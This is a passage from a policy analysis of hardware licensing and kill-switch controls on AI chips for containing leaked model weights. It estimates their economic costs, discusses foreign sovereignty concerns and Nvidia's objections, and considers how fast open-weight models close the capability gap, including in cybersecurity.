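Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, so its figures leave out gaming cards. Sixteen of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards, with 32 GB each, have just enough memory to hold the 500 GB file, and a user might want 18 to leave room for conversations. At the launch price of $1,999 each, 18 cards cost about $36,000. Connecting that many is awkward, and they would run the model more slowly than a server built for AI, but one patient person could do it. Desktop computers with 512 GB of memory could also run the model. To control these cards and computers, a government would have to license equipment that millions of people use for games and video editing.

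### Who would pay

Ansari's survey leaves out economic costs, and nobody seems to have published a full estimate. The figures below are rough, and several rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. They are based on assumed sales of five million controlled chips a year and, for lost speed and failures, an assumed stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, all with the control.

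| Cost | Who pays first | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Chip makers | $500 million a year |
| Extra chip area | Chip buyers | Up to $3.4 billion a year |
| Lost speed | Chip owners | $13 billion a year |
| Signing authority | Taxpayers or licence holders | $190 million a year |
| Inspectors and location servers | Taxpayers | $25 million a year |
| Lost foreign sales | Chip makers | $7 billion a year |
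| A 37-day failure | Everyone who relies on AI | $32 billion each time |

The $500 million for design is a guess, or $100 a chip. The figure for chip area assumes that security circuits fill 2% of the chip and raise its $34,000 price by 2%, or $680. The real increase should be much smaller, because memory is the most expensive component. But Ansari thinks the 40,000 transistors Petrie budgets for each off-switch block may barely be enough once designers add protection against voltage tampering and against attempts to read secrets from the chip's power use.

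Lost speed is the largest yearly cost. A simple licence check would hardly slow a chip, but a guarantee processor that handles all the chip's data might. A 3% loss, similar to the better results for encrypted inference, would be like switching off 450,000 H100s. At August prices, renting one H100 for a year costs nearly $30,000. That rent overstates the loss for companies that own their chips, since it also covers electricity, buildings and profit.

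The public bodies would be cheap by comparison. The table includes 65 inspectors at $200,000 each, the highest estimate for a network of location servers, and a signing authority with about as much money as BIS's entire 2024 budget. The total comes to roughly $24 billion a year without any failures, and a legislature that looked only at its own budget would see about 1% of it.

Nvidia would lose about $7 billion a year in sales if a quarter of its buyers outside the United States and China switched to suppliers outside American rules. Its revenue from AI computing was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, according to Epoch AI, a rate of $148 billion a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for other countries. The loss would probably be smaller for now, because most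 big AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, so others would buy many of the chips that departing customers turned down.

The last row of the table covers a failure like the one described earlier, in which a 43-day government shutdown stops the renewal of six-day licences. American chips would be idle for about 37 days, which would cost nearly $900 million a day in rent alone. The damage to hospitals, banks and other users could be much greater.

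If someone stole the signing key and the matching public key was built into the chips' circuits, the regulator would have to start again with new chips and wait another four years or so for them to spread.

### Distrust abroad

Foreign buyers may object to a control before it exists. In July 2025, shortly after the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, China's internet regulator summoned the company. The regulator asked whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get in, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The regulator published no proof of one, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. Security may not have been the only reason, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but the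 proposal in Congress gave officials a convenient argument against the H20.

Nvidia argued against kill switches a few days later. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that building them into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He pointed to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to listen in. Researchers found flaws in it, buyers didn't want it, and the government abandoned it. Reber distinguished kill switches from features like remote wiping on a phone, which the owner controls.

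Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, and a usage licence with a published design is not a secret backdoor. But Reber is right that anyone who gained control of the licensing system could disable many chips at once. His objection applies much less to location checks, which don't need the ability to disable a chip. That may be why Nvidia could later require foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software.

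Ansari considers sovereignty a bigger obstacle to remote shut-off than engineering, and the main one overall. Countries that import chips would be giving a foreign government power over their hospitals, banks and armed forces. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear plants with their governments' consent, but it can't switch them off. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip. That would reassure importers but slow the response to a leak, and Ansari found no detailed design for it.

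Unhappy buyers don't yet have many alternatives. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, accounted for about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its share of computing power was smaller. In the last quarter of that year, Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s and Nvidia 2.96 million, according to figures published by Voronoi. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

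These figures suggest that American controls could still hold back large-scale training in countries that depend on imported chips, but would do much less to limit the use of leaked models. Measured by computing power, Huawei's shipments in that one quarter would be enough for more than 50 groups to run 10,000 agents each on the trillion-parameter model. If 3% of the world's new computing power came from suppliers who refused to add the control, the uncontrolled share after four years would be 9% instead of 6%, and it would never fall below 3%.

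China also has a large number of uncontrolled American chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. Stricter rules could also strengthen Chinese suppliers. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's industry.

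### How long a control stays useful

A control on a leaked model loses most of its value once anyone can lawfully download a model that is just as capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had been the first to reach Kimi's score, 93 days earlier. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released, so if Fable 5.1 had leaked on its release date, a perfect control would have been useful for about nine weeks, judging by this index.

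The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for such work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier group of models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from tests of separate skills, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks.

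Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. This suggests that public tests may overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare for the questions. These studies also measure the lag from public release, so a model leaked before its release would keep its lead for longer.

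Even ten months is short compared with the five and a half to eight years needed to build and spread the controls. The controls would have to be in place before a leak, and would help for only a few months after each one. If a serious leak happened every two years and the controls preserved a five-month lead each time, then at $24 billion a year, each month of delay would cost nearly $10 billion. Few would pay that to contain leaks alone, so governments would have to justify chip controls mainly by what they do about smuggling and large-scale training.

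The lag could lengthen if publishers of open weights became more cautious. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Governments could also lengthen the lag by restricting powerful open-weight models, but that would affect everyone who uses them lawfully.

Supporters of controls can reply that a few months matter a lot to people who defend computer networks. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities. The best example so far is the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has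 an interest in showing that its approach succeeded. But software companies did change their behaviour. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release.

GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues also consider strong at cyberattacks, came out in August, less than five months after Mythos Preview. By then, many organisations had probably not installed all the patches they needed. Henry Papadatos, an AI safety advocate quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can. Publishing a fix also carries some risk. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that attackers can sometimes use a fix to work out the flaw before users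 receive the update.

There is no clear sign yet that ordinary people are worse off. Polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But the September poll came only weeks after GLM-5.3's release, and a poll of individuals would miss many attacks on companies.

The head start in 2026 came from Anthropic's decision to limit access, which required no new hardware. If the weights had leaked in April, chip controls could have protected that head start against attackers who needed thousands of GPUs, but probably not against a skilled group with one old server. The value of a delay also depends on the type of danger. A software company can often write a patch in days, while a health service would need much longer to prepare for a new pathogen.
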